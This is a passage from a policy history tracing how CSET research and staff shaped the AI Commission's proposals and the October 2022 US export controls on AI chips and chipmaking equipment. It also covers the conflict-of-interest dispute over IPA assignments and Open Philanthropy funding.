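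The commissioners cited page 20 of Khan's January 2021 paper in two endnotes to this proposal. In endnote 21, they wrote that EUV machines are the only ones able to mass-produce chips at 5 nanometers, and that ArF immersion machines are the only others able to do so at 28 nanometers or below. Khan had made the same point on the page they cited.

Endnote 24 supports the commissioners' fallback proposal, which was to restrict other equipment together with allies if existing controls had failed to slow China. For example, they suggested working with Japan and the United Kingdom to restrict atomic layer etching tools, which remove material from a chip in extremely thin layers. Khan had named the same tools and partners.

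The commissioners also used some of Khan's material without a footnote. They wanted to restrict parts for EUV machines, including light sources, mirrors and laser amplifiers, and Khan had listed the same three parts in the same order. Both the Commission and Khan also included resist processing tools, which treat the light-sensitive coating on a chip, and both expected controls to make it harder for China to repair machines it already had. The Commission's staff evidently relied on Khan's paper for this proposal more than the two endnotes suggest.

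It is harder to establish who persuaded the commissioners to adopt the policy. They cited a Reuters article, not Khan, for presumptive denial itself in endnote 22. Reuters had reported that the Trump administration pressed the Dutch government hard in 2019 to stop ASML from selling an EUV machine to SMIC. Khan and Flynn praised the Dutch decision not to renew ASML's license as a good start, so American officials were already using this chokepoint before CSET recommended it. American Affairs, a policy journal, describes China hawks in the Trump administration who saw American companies' dominance in chipmaking tools and design software as a key policy lever. *The Art of Balancing Economic and National Security*, an advocacy paper from October 2020, calls the debate over selling such equipment to China "long-running".

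Khan reported that the Commerce Department already applied presumptive denial to particular Chinese companies, including Huawei and Fujian Jinhua. The commissioners wanted to apply it to every Chinese buyer of a certain type of machine.

CSET probably contributed by widening the existing policy and filling in the details. The Trump administration's campaign in the Netherlands concerned EUV machines, whereas Khan and Flynn had called in April 2020 for presumptive denial of export licenses for older photolithography machines too. They did so eleven months before the *Final Report*, so CSET may have influenced the proposal well before the paper that the commissioners cited came out. The endnotes do not show when the staff first read CSET's work, or whether Matheny recommended it to them.

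The commissioners were less clear than Khan about where to draw the line. They wrote that ArF immersion machines could make chips at 16 nanometers and below, but explained in endnote 21 that only the more sophisticated models could. If they meant to stop sales of every ArF immersion machine, the controls would affect Chinese factories making 28-nanometer chips and many making 45-nanometer ones. By Khan's figures, moving the line from 16 to 28 nanometers would raise the value of the affected equipment market from $1.1 billion to $7.5 billion a year.

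### Research on technology transfer and talent

CSET publications appear in four of the 51 endnotes to the *Blueprint for Action* for Chapter 14. Two are the notes on chip machines, and the other two, endnotes 30 and 40, concern China's efforts to obtain foreign research and recruit scientists.

In endnote 30, the commissioners used CSET's findings to argue that the United States should work with its allies to protect research. CSET had found that two-thirds of the overseas professional associations that transferred technology to China, and a third of the scientists with awards from China's Thousand Talents recruitment program, were outside the United States. The commissioners also cited Remco Zwetsloot of CSET on foreign governments' concerns about research with China, and a Brookings paper on technology transfer by Andrew Imbrie and Ryan Fedasiuk. In endnote 40, they cited William Hannas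 and Huey-meei Chang of CSET for the claim that China used recruitment programs to gain a "high ground" of AI experts.

The commissioners had many other sources on these subjects. They relied on Senate investigators and an FBI official for evidence about recruitment programs, and they cited JASON, a group of scientists who advise the government, on the value of making researchers disclose foreign ties. They also cited a Pentagon study of Chinese investment and papers from the Hoover Institution and the Australian Strategic Policy Institute. Since so many sources agreed, the commissioners would almost certainly have proposed tighter research security even without CSET.

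In NSCAI's *Technology Protection*, a summary of Chapter 14, the commissioners also used CSET research to argue that the United States did not have to cut most research ties with China. They cited Zwetsloot's finding that 85 to 90 percent of top Chinese students who earned PhDs at American universities stayed in the country afterward. If Washington turned such students away for fear of espionage, the United States would lose many scientists, some of whom would probably work in China instead.

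The commissioners still wanted special visa reviews for researchers with ties to foreign military or intelligence institutions, and did not think this conflicted with welcoming most Chinese students. Khan took a similar position on the chip industry. American employers need a license to show certain technical data to foreign staff, and Khan wanted officials to apply this rule narrowly and quickly so foreigners could keep working in the industry.

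Zwetsloot's figure came from a paper published by the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, so anyone who counted only citations that name CSET would miss it. They would also count some very minor citations. In the introduction to NSCAI's *Draft Final Report* (2021), for example, the commissioners supported the statement that hackers already had AI tools by citing a CSET study of automated cyberattacks, a security company's threat report, a National Academies workshop and a hacking program on GitHub.

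### The limits the commissioners set

The commissioners wanted the United States to remain two generations ahead of China in designing and manufacturing the most advanced chips. They intended export controls to slow China down, and wrote in a draft executive order that such measures were not meant to stop competitors "in their tracks". They also thought controls could not replace investment at home, and paired them with a tax credit for the American chip industry.

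Robert Work, the vice chair, believed the United States already had this lead. According to a report quoted by WestExec, a consulting firm, he warned in March 2021 that the country could end up two generations behind if China absorbed Taiwan, where companies made much of the world's hardware. Controls on chipmaking machines would not reduce that risk. By Khan's count, Chinese companies were three generations behind the best manufacturers but only one generation behind in design, since they could already design 7-nanometer chips. Withholding photolithography machines would not directly widen the design gap, because a Chinese designer could send its work to a foreign factory unless other rules prevented it.

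The commissioners decided that controls on AI algorithms would probably fail because algorithms were widely available and in commercial use. They also opposed sweeping controls on general-use chips because they expected such controls to hurt American companies and perhaps make the country less competitive overall. They agreed on this with Khan, who had said in China Tech Threat's *Summarizing CSET on Security Without Collateral Damage* that policymakers should target controls at particular security goals and limit their side effects.

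The *Blueprint for Action* recommended far milder controls on high-end AI chips than those BIS announced in October 2022. A company could keep selling the chips to China if it certified that the buyer would not use them to violate human rights, for instance through mass surveillance, and reported its sales to BIS every quarter. This would still have been a change, since Khan had found that the general list of controlled exports did not cover graphics processors, which are widely used to train AI systems.

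The commissioners' caution about AI chips shows that they adopted Khan's method without fully accepting his reason for it. He valued China's dependence because it would let democracies refuse advanced chips to the Chinese military and other dangerous users while selling to everyone else. The commissioners doubted that rules about how buyers used a product could keep technology from a determined adversary. For example, a company could buy chips for a harmless purpose and then pass them to the army. If the commissioners were right, dependence would give democracies less power over China than Khan hoped, and controls on machines would be useful mainly for keeping China behind.

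The commissioners also said that any new export control should focus on a chokepoint where it would affect a rival's military capabilities more than American industry, and should have a clear goal that accounted for the time and money the rival would need to develop a substitute. Washington should coordinate the control with any ally able to make the same product. Many allies lacked the legal power to impose controls on their own, so the commissioners wanted American diplomats to press them to change their laws.

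The commissioners did not think the departments had enough technical knowledge to apply this test. Congress had told the Commerce Department in 2018 to identify emerging and foundational technologies that needed controls, but by March 2021 it had not named any. The department's committee of outside experts on emerging technology did not meet between June 2018 and May 2020. The commissioners proposed a network of research centers to advise on export controls, and more staff and technical expertise for the offices that wrote the rules.

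## CSET staff appointed to the White House, State and Commerce

The commissioners had wanted more technical experts in the offices that wrote export rules, and the Biden administration found several at CSET. Matheny joined the White House in March 2021, the month the Commission reported. At least seven others from CSET took posts there or in the State and Commerce Departments. Some came on IPA assignments, temporary federal posts for people who stay on the payroll of a university or nonprofit. (The initials stand for the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970.)

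| Person | CSET role | Government post | Dates | Route of entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jason Matheny | Founding director | Joint NSC and OSTP post with three titles | March 2021 to June 2022 | White House appointment |
| Tarun Chhabra | Senior fellow | NSC senior director for technology and national security, later coordinator and deputy assistant to the president | 2021 to 2025 | White House appointment |
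| Ben Buchanan | Faculty fellow, then director of the CyberAI project | NSC director for technology and national security, then White House special adviser for AI | 2021 to January 2025 (special adviser from June 2023) | IPA assignment from Georgetown |
| Saif Khan | Research fellow | NSC director for technology and national security; counselor to the commerce secretary | From 2021; end dates unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
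| Andrew Lohn | Senior fellow | NSC director for emerging technology | 2023 | IPA assignment from CSET |
| Emily Weinstein | Research fellow | Senior adviser at BIS | In post by May 2024 | IPA assignment with a CSET fellowship |
| Ryan Fedasiuk | Research analyst | State Department adviser on China | 2022 to 2024 | CSET fellowship |
| Andrew Imbrie | Senior fellow | Senior adviser at the U.S. Mission to the United Nations | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |

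### The White House appointments

According to FedScoop, a trade publication on government technology, Matheny was deputy assistant to the president for technology and national security, coordinator for the same subject at the NSC, and deputy director for national security at OSTP. He therefore worked for both the staff that coordinated security policy and the office that coordinated science. An unnamed official told FedScoop that the administration wanted to make new technologies "safe, secure, and beneficial to free societies". Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, used almost the same words after the commissioners briefed him, but he wrote that the United States and its allies had to keep leading in AI to achieve this.

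Chhabra's first job was more plainly about competition. CSET announced that he would assess America's position in emerging technology as part of a plan to bring security and economic policy together. He had already written that China might prove a more formidable threat to democracy than the Soviet Union had been, a passage quoted in the Institute for China-America Studies' 2021 profile, *Tarun Chhabra*. He later held two of Matheny's three titles, according to the Aspen Security Forum's *Tarun Chhabra*, presumably after Matheny left.

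Buchanan stayed for all four years of the administration. Legal Tech News' *The Race for AI Supremacy Is Fundamentally About National Security* (2025) dates his time as special adviser from June 2023. The Berkman Klein Center's *A Conversation with Ben Buchanan on National Security and AI Policy* gives him that title from 2021, but this probably combines two jobs. The host of a think tank event, transcribed in CSIS's *International AI Policy* (2024), introduced him as special adviser and said he had previously been an NSC director.

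Khan's dates are harder to establish. The Institute for Progress biography *Saif Khan* lists his posts at the NSC and as counselor for critical and emerging technologies to the commerce secretary, but dates neither. In the ChinaTalk interview *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, Buchanan recalled Khan as part of a small group that arrived at the White House in 2021. While on the NSC staff, Khan was also a visiting professor at ARLIS, a University of Maryland security laboratory, which would fit an IPA assignment but doesn't prove he had one.

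CSET's *Andrew Lohn* describes Lohn's NSC job as an assignment under an agreement with the center, and the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Drew Lohn Bio* (2026) dates the job to 2023.

### The appointments at State and Commerce

Weinstein worked in the offices of BIS's under secretary and of its assistant secretary for export administration, according to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Emily Weinstein*. Defense Priorities' *Emily Weinstein* describes her as simultaneously an IPA adviser and CSET's "Commerce Department Fellow". *Emily Weinstein*, a biography for a conference that seems to have taken place in May 2024, lists her in both roles.

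Fedasiuk went to the State Department on a similar fellowship, which CSET sponsored, according to CNAS's *Ryan Fedasiuk*. CSET also lists Dahlia Peterson, a researcher on Chinese surveillance, as a former State Department fellow, but does not describe her work there.

Imbrie advised the ambassador and deputy ambassador at the U.S. Mission to the United Nations on cyber and emerging technology policy. CSET's *Andrew Imbrie* also confirms that he advised the Commission while at the center, which makes him, after Matheny, the best-documented link between CSET, the Commission and the administration.

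### Commission staff who had not worked at CSET

Some officials came from the Commission's own staff. Christopher McGuire, a longtime career official, had been one of its directors for research and analysis. He was deputy senior director for technology and national security at the NSC from 2022 to 2024, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Chris McGuire*. Buchanan placed him in the 2021 group. McGuire also worked at OSTP at some point, which may explain the difference in dates.

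Seth Center, a historian who had served on the NSC staff, led the writing of the Commission's *Final Report*. He then advised the Special Competitive Studies Project, according to Sunnylands' *Dr. Seth Center*. Eric Schmidt had founded that group to carry on the Commission's work. Center later became the State Department's acting special envoy for critical and emerging technology, according to Constellation Research's *Seth Center*.

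Neither Center's nor McGuire's biography mentions a CSET job. Any part of Biden's policy that resembles the Commission's advice could have come through them as easily as through Matheny. Center had written the advice down, and McGuire worked on the same subjects as Chhabra, Khan and Buchanan.

Teddy Collins, the fifth member of the group Buchanan described, came from neither place, as far as his public record shows. He is evidently the Tantum Collins whom Senator Ted Cruz later identified as an NSC staff member who had spent five years at Google DeepMind.

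### What each post allowed

NSC staff work mainly through meetings and papers. The Institute for Global Affairs' *Who's Who on Trump's National Security Council?* (2025) describes four levels of meetings. At the lowest level, officials from the departments meet in policy coordination committees. Above them, the departments' second-ranking officials meet as the Deputies Committee, and cabinet members meet as the Principals Committee, which the national security adviser chairs. The president chairs the full council at the top level.

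A senior director such as Chhabra typically runs committees at the lowest level, while directors such as Khan, Buchanan and Lohn prepare the papers and press the departments for answers. This gives fairly junior people a good deal of power over which options reach the cabinet. They can't settle the matter, because a department that dislikes a proposal can take its objection to the next committee up. The Senate does not confirm NSC staff, so senators have no confirmation hearing at which to ask about their views or funding.

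Buchanan told ChinaTalk that he had arrived thinking that somebody, maybe the president, made a decision and then it happened. When he argued a point in one meeting, a colleague called him "Professor Buchanan" and told him that he had worked out the theory but the people in the room were dealing with practice. He said Sullivan gave the group plenty of freedom and heard its members out when few others cared about AI. He also called his own view of how far to go against China "maximalist" and said Sullivan had to weigh concerns that Buchanan did not. Buchanan has an interest in the reputation of policies he worked on, but his account gives his superiors much of the credit. He describes a staff that could persuade them but not overrule them.

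Matheny and later Chhabra had more authority, since they were responsible for a whole field of policy. According to his Aspen Security Forum biography, Chhabra led the development of policy on export controls, industrial strategy, investment and data security, and conducted diplomacy on these subjects with allies including Japan and the European Union. McGuire crafted and carried out much of the same program, according to his Council on Foreign Relations biography. People usually write or approve their own biographies, so these are good evidence of what the two men were responsible for, but not of who came up with each policy.

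As special adviser, Buchanan dealt less with the NSC and more with the chief of staff's office and domestic policy, where he said he had more control. Hiring was one of his priorities, and he estimated that the administration had brought in more than a thousand people in 2023 and 2024 to help agencies handle AI.

The Commerce posts were closer to the rulemaking. As counselor, Khan was the secretary's principal adviser on AI and coordinated the department's AI policy, so he could take a dispute directly to the secretary, who oversaw BIS. Weinstein worked inside BIS. As advisers, both could influence the wording of a rule but could not issue one.

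At the State Department, Fedasiuk helped launch the Office of China Coordination and was the government's main contact for the Chinese embassy, according to the Federalist Society's *Ryan Fedasiuk*. The job let him observe relations with Beijing closely but gave him no power to regulate technology. Center represented the department on technology as acting envoy. Imbrie's influence depended on whether two ambassadors took his advice.

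### How Buchanan's IPA assignment worked

The Washington Examiner used the Freedom of Information Act to obtain documents about Buchanan's hiring and published its findings in April 2026. The documents show the usual steps of an assignment.

1. An agency looks for someone with skills it can't easily hire. Matheny, who had recently left CSET for the White House, chose Buchanan, who was still there, to help develop the administration's AI policies.
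2. The agency and the person's employer sign a written agreement, which federal rules require.
3. The person starts the federal job without giving up the old one. Buchanan took leave from his Georgetown professorship.
4. The employer keeps paying. Georgetown continued to cover Buchanan's salary and benefits.
5. The government may repay the employer. In this case it reimbursed Georgetown at the end of every month.
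6. When the assignment ends, the person can go back. Lohn returned to CSET, for example.

The fifth step, in which the government repays the employer, makes a large ethical difference. Without it, an outside organization is paying someone to do the government's work. If the government repaid Georgetown in full, as the Washington Examiner's account implies, taxpayers rather than CSET's donors paid for Buchanan's work.

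Who paid for Weinstein and Fedasiuk is less clear. Their fellowships carried CSET's name, and Fedasiuk's biography uses the word "sponsored", which suggests that the center paid at least part of the cost. If it did, most of the money probably came from Open Philanthropy, which provided nearly all of CSET's funding. The critics have written much more about Buchanan, but the two fellowships may better illustrate their concern.

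### The conflict-of-interest dispute

The public argument began in October 2023 with Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. Most of the article is about the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that pays the salaries of technology fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Open Philanthropy gave Horizon nearly $3 million for its first fellows.

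People often confuse Horizon with CSET, and the two have ties. Horizon's co-founder is Remco Zwetsloot, whose research on Chinese students the commissioners had cited. He and Horizon's senior director for programs used to work at CSET, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*, and Horizon has placed fellows at CSET. But a Horizon fellow in a Senate office is not a CSET appointee, and most of Politico's examples were such fellows.

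Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight told Politico that congressional fellows should not work on issues in which their funder has a policy interest. Former congressman David Skaggs, who had long chaired the board of the House's ethics office, wanted full disclosure of where such fellows came from.

The reporters also described the funder's links to AI companies. In 2021, Moskovitz had joined a $124 million investment in Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models. Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy sat on Anthropic's board, and Holden Karnofsky, the foundation's former chief executive, was married to Anthropic's president. Matheny joined the company's five-member Long-Term Benefit Trust in September 2023, more than a year after he left the White House.

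Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, said the companies might gain if the government required a license to build advanced AI, because only a few rich firms could meet the conditions and the rule would protect them from competitors. Mike Levine, a spokesman for Open Philanthropy, replied that the richest companies would bear the costs of such rules, because only they were building the most dangerous systems. He said it was misguided to think that money motivated the foundation or its grantees. Moskovitz promised to put any profit from Anthropic into philanthropy. CSET said it had complete discretion over its research and recommendations.

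Raji's objection is stronger than Levine acknowledged. A rule can cost a large company more money and still do more harm to a small one that can't afford to comply. But her objection concerns licensing, and export controls on China would not shut American start-ups out of the market in the same way.

In July 2024, Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, took up the charge in letters to the Commerce and Transportation Departments, the Federal Trade Commission and the National Science Foundation, according to the committee's *Sen. Cruz Opens Investigation into Big Tech Funding Salaries*. He had noticed that Biden's 2023 order on AI gave agencies more than 100 tasks, but that the White House had reported only 150 AI hires by April 2024. He suspected that IPA staff were doing the rest of the work. In the letter to Commerce (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024), he wrote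 that Moskovitz was paying the salaries of "his fellows" at the NSC, the Defense Department and Commerce. He concluded that large AI companies were in effect influencing policy from the inside.

His evidence for this was thin. He took the claim about Moskovitz from a New York Post article. He also generalized from a philanthropist who had invested in an AI company to "large AI technology companies" without showing that any company was involved in the appointments. He did not name CSET or Buchanan in the Commerce letter.

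Cruz had better evidence for his complaint about secrecy. Citing a 2022 report by congressional auditors, he noted that agencies do not have to report IPA assignments to the government's personnel office, so outsiders could not easily find out how many there were or who paid for them. He asked Commerce for each person's name, title and duties, and for the written agreements. In September 2024 he also wrote to Matheny at RAND, a large research institute, asking him to identify all RAND staff who had worked with the government, according to the Benton Institute's *Sen Cruz Sounds Alarm Over Industry Role* (2024).

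Cruz's concern about outside salaries was not new. Axios' *Ted Cruz probes tech money funding Biden AI staff* (2024) reported that technology executives had earlier helped fund dozens of science jobs in the administration through the same act. Cruz's main example was Schmidt, who had supported staff at OSTP.

The Washington Examiner's documents tied the dispute to Buchanan. Its reporter linked Moskovitz, who funded CSET through Open Philanthropy and invested in Anthropic at around the time Matheny and Buchanan entered the White House, to Buchanan's later work on chip controls. The reporter also noted that Anthropic asked the Trump administration in 2025 to keep those controls.

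Buchanan replied that he had obeyed the law and the government's ethics rules, and that his only bosses were Biden and senior White House officials. He said he had always worked for American leadership in AI and for safe technology, and pointed out that President Trump had also hired AI experts under the act.

The order of events supports him on the main point. Khan and Flynn had called for tighter controls on chipmaking equipment in April 2020, and Buchanan had argued in August 2020 that computing power was the key to competition in AI. Anthropic did not yet exist, so they can't have formed these views to protect Moskovitz's stake in it. Buchanan told ChinaTalk that the strongest technical signal he saw in 2020 was a paper showing how AI improved as developers used more computing power. Dario Amodei wrote it with colleagues who later helped him found Anthropic, so the company's future founders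 did influence Buchanan through their published research.

The Washington Examiner reported no instruction from a donor in the documents. This is limited evidence that no donor gave one, because the NSC's files are not subject to the Freedom of Information Act. Journalists therefore cannot request the memos and emails in which an improper request would most likely appear.

A conflict of interest can also exist without anyone giving instructions. Ethics rules exist because people may favor those who pay them, or might pay them later, unasked. Stretton and Skaggs could accept everything Buchanan said and still want the public to know who funded his center. Moskovitz seems to have accepted part of this argument. In 2025 he moved his Anthropic stake, by then reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict.

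### Other reasons for the hires

Several of these people would have been strong candidates if CSET had never existed. A new Democratic administration commonly brings back people from the last one, and Chhabra and Imbrie had both served under President Obama. Chhabra wrote speeches for the defense secretary from 2013 to 2015 and served on the NSC staff from 2015 to 2017. Imbrie spent four years at the State Department as a planner and speechwriter for Secretary John Kerry. ICAS noted Chhabra's close working relationships with Rush Doshi and Mira Rapp-Hooper, two of Biden's Asia specialists. CSET's *Tarun Chhabra* shows that he was also a fellow at the Brookings Institution, and no one treats his appointment as evidence of Brookings' power.

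Matheny's earlier career in intelligence probably earned him his seat on the Commission. ARLIS describes him as a senior civil servant in the Biden administration.

CSET probably mattered more for the others. Khan became known there for his work on chip policy. Buchanan was already an established writer on cybersecurity, but his former boss hired him. Weinstein and Fedasiuk entered government through fellowships that CSET set up. The center generally did the most for the careers of people in the least powerful posts, with Buchanan as the main exception.

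The government was also short of people who understood the technology. Zwetsloot told Politico that agencies should have their own permanent experts, partly so that corporate lobbyists could not overpower them, and that he hoped programs like his would one day be unnecessary. Politico found critics of the network who agreed about the shortage. Buchanan said the supply chain for chips is so complicated that an official or think tank author who understands it has a large advantage in a policy debate. By that account, CSET's staff got their jobs because they had studied a subject that few others in Washington knew. Open Philanthropy had paid for much of that study, so the donor still played a part in their appointments.

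### Later jobs

Matheny went to RAND, which announced in June 2022 that he would become its president and chief executive on July 5 (RAND, 2022). He still held the post in May 2026 (RAND, 2026).

Chhabra joined Anthropic as head of national security policy. In February 2026 he held that job and a visiting fellowship at the Hoover Institution, according to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Tarun Chhabra Bio* (2026). Buchanan became an assistant professor at Johns Hopkins University's School of Advanced International Studies, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Ben Buchanan*. He disclosed in his ChinaTalk interview that he also did some advising for Anthropic and other AI and cybersecurity companies.

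These later ties have given the critics a new argument, because officials who expect to work in an industry may go easier on it while in office. There is no public evidence that either man discussed a job with Anthropic while in government, and the policies they are best known for angered Nvidia, a far richer potential employer.

Khan advised the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party and is now a fellow at the Institute for Progress, where his recent subjects include the sale of Nvidia's AI chips to China. McGuire is at the Council on Foreign Relations. Fedasiuk went to the American Enterprise Institute, and Imbrie took a professorship at Georgetown. Weinstein directs the technology team at the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. Lohn was back at CSET by April 2026, leading the CyberAI project that Buchanan had run before going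 to the White House.

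## The chip export controls of October 2022

On October 7, 2022, BIS announced that it would refuse most licenses to sell China the fastest AI chips or the equipment to make advanced chips. Former CSET researchers on the NSC staff had been working toward such controls since Biden took office. The controls were stricter in several ways than what CSET or the Commission had proposed, so their reports alone can't explain them.

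### How the White House prepared the rule

The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025) draws on interviews with more than two dozen current and former officials, many of them anonymous. It reports that Chhabra, Khan, Buchanan, Matheny and their colleagues had instructions to work on controls for chipmaking equipment as early as the transition, the eleven weeks between Biden's election and inauguration.

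The article does not identify who gave the instructions, and how much credit CSET deserves depends largely on who did. If it was Sullivan or someone equally senior, the incoming administration already wanted the policy and may have hired these people partly to carry it out. If Chhabra suggested the work and got permission for it, he brought the idea into the administration.

The group inherited a legal tool from the Trump administration. In 2019 Trump's Commerce Department put Huawei on the Entity List, a register of foreign organizations that need a license to receive American technology. Gregory Allen of CSIS told the reporters that the listing hurt Huawei far less than officials had promised, because companies argued that goods shipped from other countries were not American exports.

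The department responded in 2020 by using an obscure provision called the foreign direct product rule, which extends American export law to goods made abroad with American technology. TSMC then needed the US government's permission to sell chips it made in Taiwan to Huawei.

Biden's staff expanded the equipment plan to restrict AI chips themselves, and to use the foreign direct product rule so that companies in other countries could not take over the lost sales. Two people told The Wire China that Sullivan asked at a Christmas party in 2021 why the United States, if it was going to do this to China, should not also do it to Russia, which was massing troops near Ukraine. The United States did so after Russia invaded in February 2022. If the story is accurate, the China plan was well advanced ten months before the public saw it.

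Biden had approved the controls by early 2022. Former officials remembered him asking for a scalpel, and Sullivan spoke of a "small yard, high fence", meaning strict protection for a small number of technologies. But four people remembered Biden telling his staff to "go for the jugular" in economic and technological competition with China more generally. Supporters of broad and narrow controls could therefore both claim to be following the president.

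Several former officials called Chhabra a key architect of the policy because he got the Commerce, Defense, Energy and State Departments to cooperate. A former Commerce official said that Chhabra knew what he wanted from the day he arrived, and that the White House took existing law and "stretched the rubber band as far as it could go". Matheny's role is less clear. He was at the White House when Biden approved the controls, but he left in June 2022, four months before BIS published them.

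Several pressures affected the timing of the controls. Nvidia was preparing for full production of the H100, its most powerful AI chip, and officials wanted to act before Chinese companies could buy it. Talks with Japan and the Netherlands were going slowly. On August 2, House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan, and China sent almost two hundred aircraft into the island's air defense zone within a week and fired missiles into the surrounding waters. A former official said these exercises did not prompt the controls but made steps already under way more urgent.

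Later in August the administration privately told Nvidia that it needed a license to sell the H100 and the older A100 to China. The restriction became public on September 1 and also affected Nvidia's competitor AMD, according to CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*. The administration then faced weeks of criticism for a policy that outsiders had seen only part of.

BIS was meanwhile reviewing its own China policy, as Alan Estevez, the under secretary who ran the bureau, had told Congress in July. The White House seems to have wanted stricter controls than Commerce did, though the clearest evidence is from the following year, when officials argued for months about which chips an update should ban.

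One person told The Wire China that Secretary Gina Raimondo's Commerce Department, which had issued the rules, proposed letting Nvidia sell a chip "basically equivalent" to one it had designed to fit just under the 2022 limits. The White House and the three other departments involved rejected the idea. Raimondo did support extending the controls to more countries.

### "As large of a lead as possible"

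Three weeks before BIS published the rule, Sullivan explained the thinking behind it to the Special Competitive Studies Project, the Commission's private successor. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, Sullivan (2022) said the United States had followed a "sliding scale" and had been content to stay a couple of generations ahead in important technologies. He thought this was no longer enough, and wanted the United States to have "as large of a lead as possible" in foundational technologies, including the most advanced computing and memory chips.

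Under a sliding scale, officials loosen the limit as technology improves. Once American companies are selling a newer generation of chip, they may sell the older one to China, which stays behind but keeps getting better chips. Officials who want the largest possible lead can instead keep the limit fixed, so the gap grows each time the leading companies improve their products.

The Commission's goal of a two-generation lead reflected the older approach, so Sullivan was in effect telling the Commission's successors that their target had been too modest.

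He also said that the sanctions on Russia had forced it to use chips from dishwashers in military equipment. He concluded that export controls could harm an adversary and weaken its forces over time, as well as keep technology out of its hands. Like the commissioners, he paired the controls with investment at home. Biden had just signed the CHIPS and Science Act, which set aside $52 billion for American chip manufacturing and research.

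ChinaTalk's *New Chip Export Controls Explained* named the new approach the "Sullivan Tech Doctrine". CSIS's *Seismic Shift* cites the speech as evidence that the October rule broke with the strategy behind decades of American and allied export controls.

### The chip threshold

BIS set two tests in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), the official text of the rule. A chip needed a license for China only if it met both:

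- It could exchange data with other chips at a total of 600 gigabytes per second or more.
- It had a processing score of 4,800 or more.

The score is the number of operations a chip can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of each operation. Bit length is the number of binary digits used to represent a number. Longer numbers are more precise but take more computation, so multiplying by bit length lets officials compare a chip that does many rough calculations with one that does fewer precise ones.

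Nvidia's A100 can work at several levels of precision. A datasheet from Nvidia gives its speeds, from which the scores follow.

| Type of calculation on the A100 | Trillion operations per second | Bit length | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit integer | 624 | 8 | 4,992 |
| 16-bit floating point | 312 | 16 | 4,992 |
| 64-bit floating point, on the chip's specialized units | 19.5 | 64 | 1,248 |

BIS counts the highest score, so the A100 scored 4,992, 4 percent over the limit. (BIS told companies to ignore the doubled speeds that Nvidia advertises for data in which the chip can skip many zeros.) The A100's link to other chips ran at 600 gigabytes per second, exactly the limit in the other test. BIS almost certainly set both limits with this chip in mind.

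Nvidia soon had a substitute, the A800, which exchanged data with other chips at 400 gigabytes per second, according to a Reuters report in The Express Tribune. A chip had to meet both tests to need a license, so at that rate the A800 did not need one, however fast it could calculate. BIS had also covered chips that a buyer could reprogram to go over the limit, and Nvidia promised that nobody could do this with the A800. Nvidia said production had begun in the third quarter of 2022, so it was adapting at about the time BIS published the rule, if not before.

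The slower link was a handicap because developers train large AI models on many chips at once, and the chips must keep exchanging results. But the link did not slow the calculations inside each chip. Nvidia could also have got under the limit by making the A100 calculate about 4 percent more slowly and leaving the link unchanged.

Thea Kendler, who oversaw export administration at BIS, later told The Wire China that deciding where to draw such lines was "fraught" and that officials had to keep updating the rules as their information changed. Any rule based on a few published specifications would have this problem, because chip designers can read them too.

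### Supercomputers, factories and American workers

BIS added a separate control for supercomputers, which it defined as systems that could perform at least 100 petaflops in 64-bit calculations, or 200 in 32-bit calculations, within 41,600 cubic feet. A petaflop is a thousand trillion calculations per second, and 41,600 cubic feet is the volume of a room 64 by 65 feet with a ten-foot ceiling. At the 64-bit speed in the table, about 5,100 A100s would reach the 64-bit threshold. Companies needed a license if they knew their chips or computers were going into such a machine in China.

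BIS also applied the foreign direct product rule to 28 Chinese organizations that were already on the Entity List. They included supercomputing centers, universities and the surveillance companies SenseTime and Megvii. BIS explained that manufacturers outside the United States made many supercomputer parts with American technology, so ordinary export controls would not cover them.

For chip factories, BIS looked at what each factory made. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) lists three products that brought a factory in China under the rule:

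- logic chips at 16 or 14 nanometers or below that use newer, non-planar transistors
- DRAM, a computer's working memory, at 18 nanometers or less
- NAND flash memory, which stores data when the power is off, with 128 layers or more

A supplier needed a license to send such a factory any item covered by American export law. BIS would presumptively deny licenses for Chinese-owned factories and consider those owned by multinationals case by case. A supplier could therefore send the same machine to a Chinese factory making older chips but not to a more advanced one. BIS also restricted items that Chinese companies could use to develop their own chipmaking equipment, which was the main way China might escape the controls.

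The clause that drew the most immediate attention required American citizens and green card holders to get a license before helping advanced Chinese chip factories, even by servicing foreign machines that American export law did not otherwise cover. Ambrose (2022) reported in *New Semiconductor Export Controls Coming Into Focus* that companies had to suspend some of their work in China at once.

The Fujian Jinhua case had shown how powerful such a withdrawal could be. BIS may have learned this directly rather than from Khan's account, since its parent, the Commerce Department, had imposed that restriction.

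BIS put the equipment controls into effect the day it announced them and the rest within two weeks. It invited comments afterward. It did not use the 2018 procedure for emerging and foundational technologies, because that required a comment period first and BIS said the matter was too urgent.

### Changes from the CSET and Commission proposals

| Subject | CSET, 2020 and 2021 | The Commission, March 2021 | BIS, October 2022 |
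|---|---|---|---|
| Chipmaking equipment | Withhold it, with a cutoff between 45 and 5 nm | Withhold EUV and ArF immersion machines | Withhold nearly everything under American jurisdiction from Chinese-owned factories making logic chips at 16 or 14 nm and below, or advanced memory |
| Licensing policy for equipment | Presumptive denial | Presumptive denial | Presumptive denial, except for multinationals' factories |
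| AI chips | Refuse military and surveillance users, sell to others | Sell if the company certifies that the buyer will respect human rights, and reports its sales | Presumptive denial for China as a whole |
| Supercomputers | Not a main proposal | Not a main proposal | License for chips and computers going into large machines |
| Work by Americans | Not a main proposal | Not a main proposal | License to help advanced factories |
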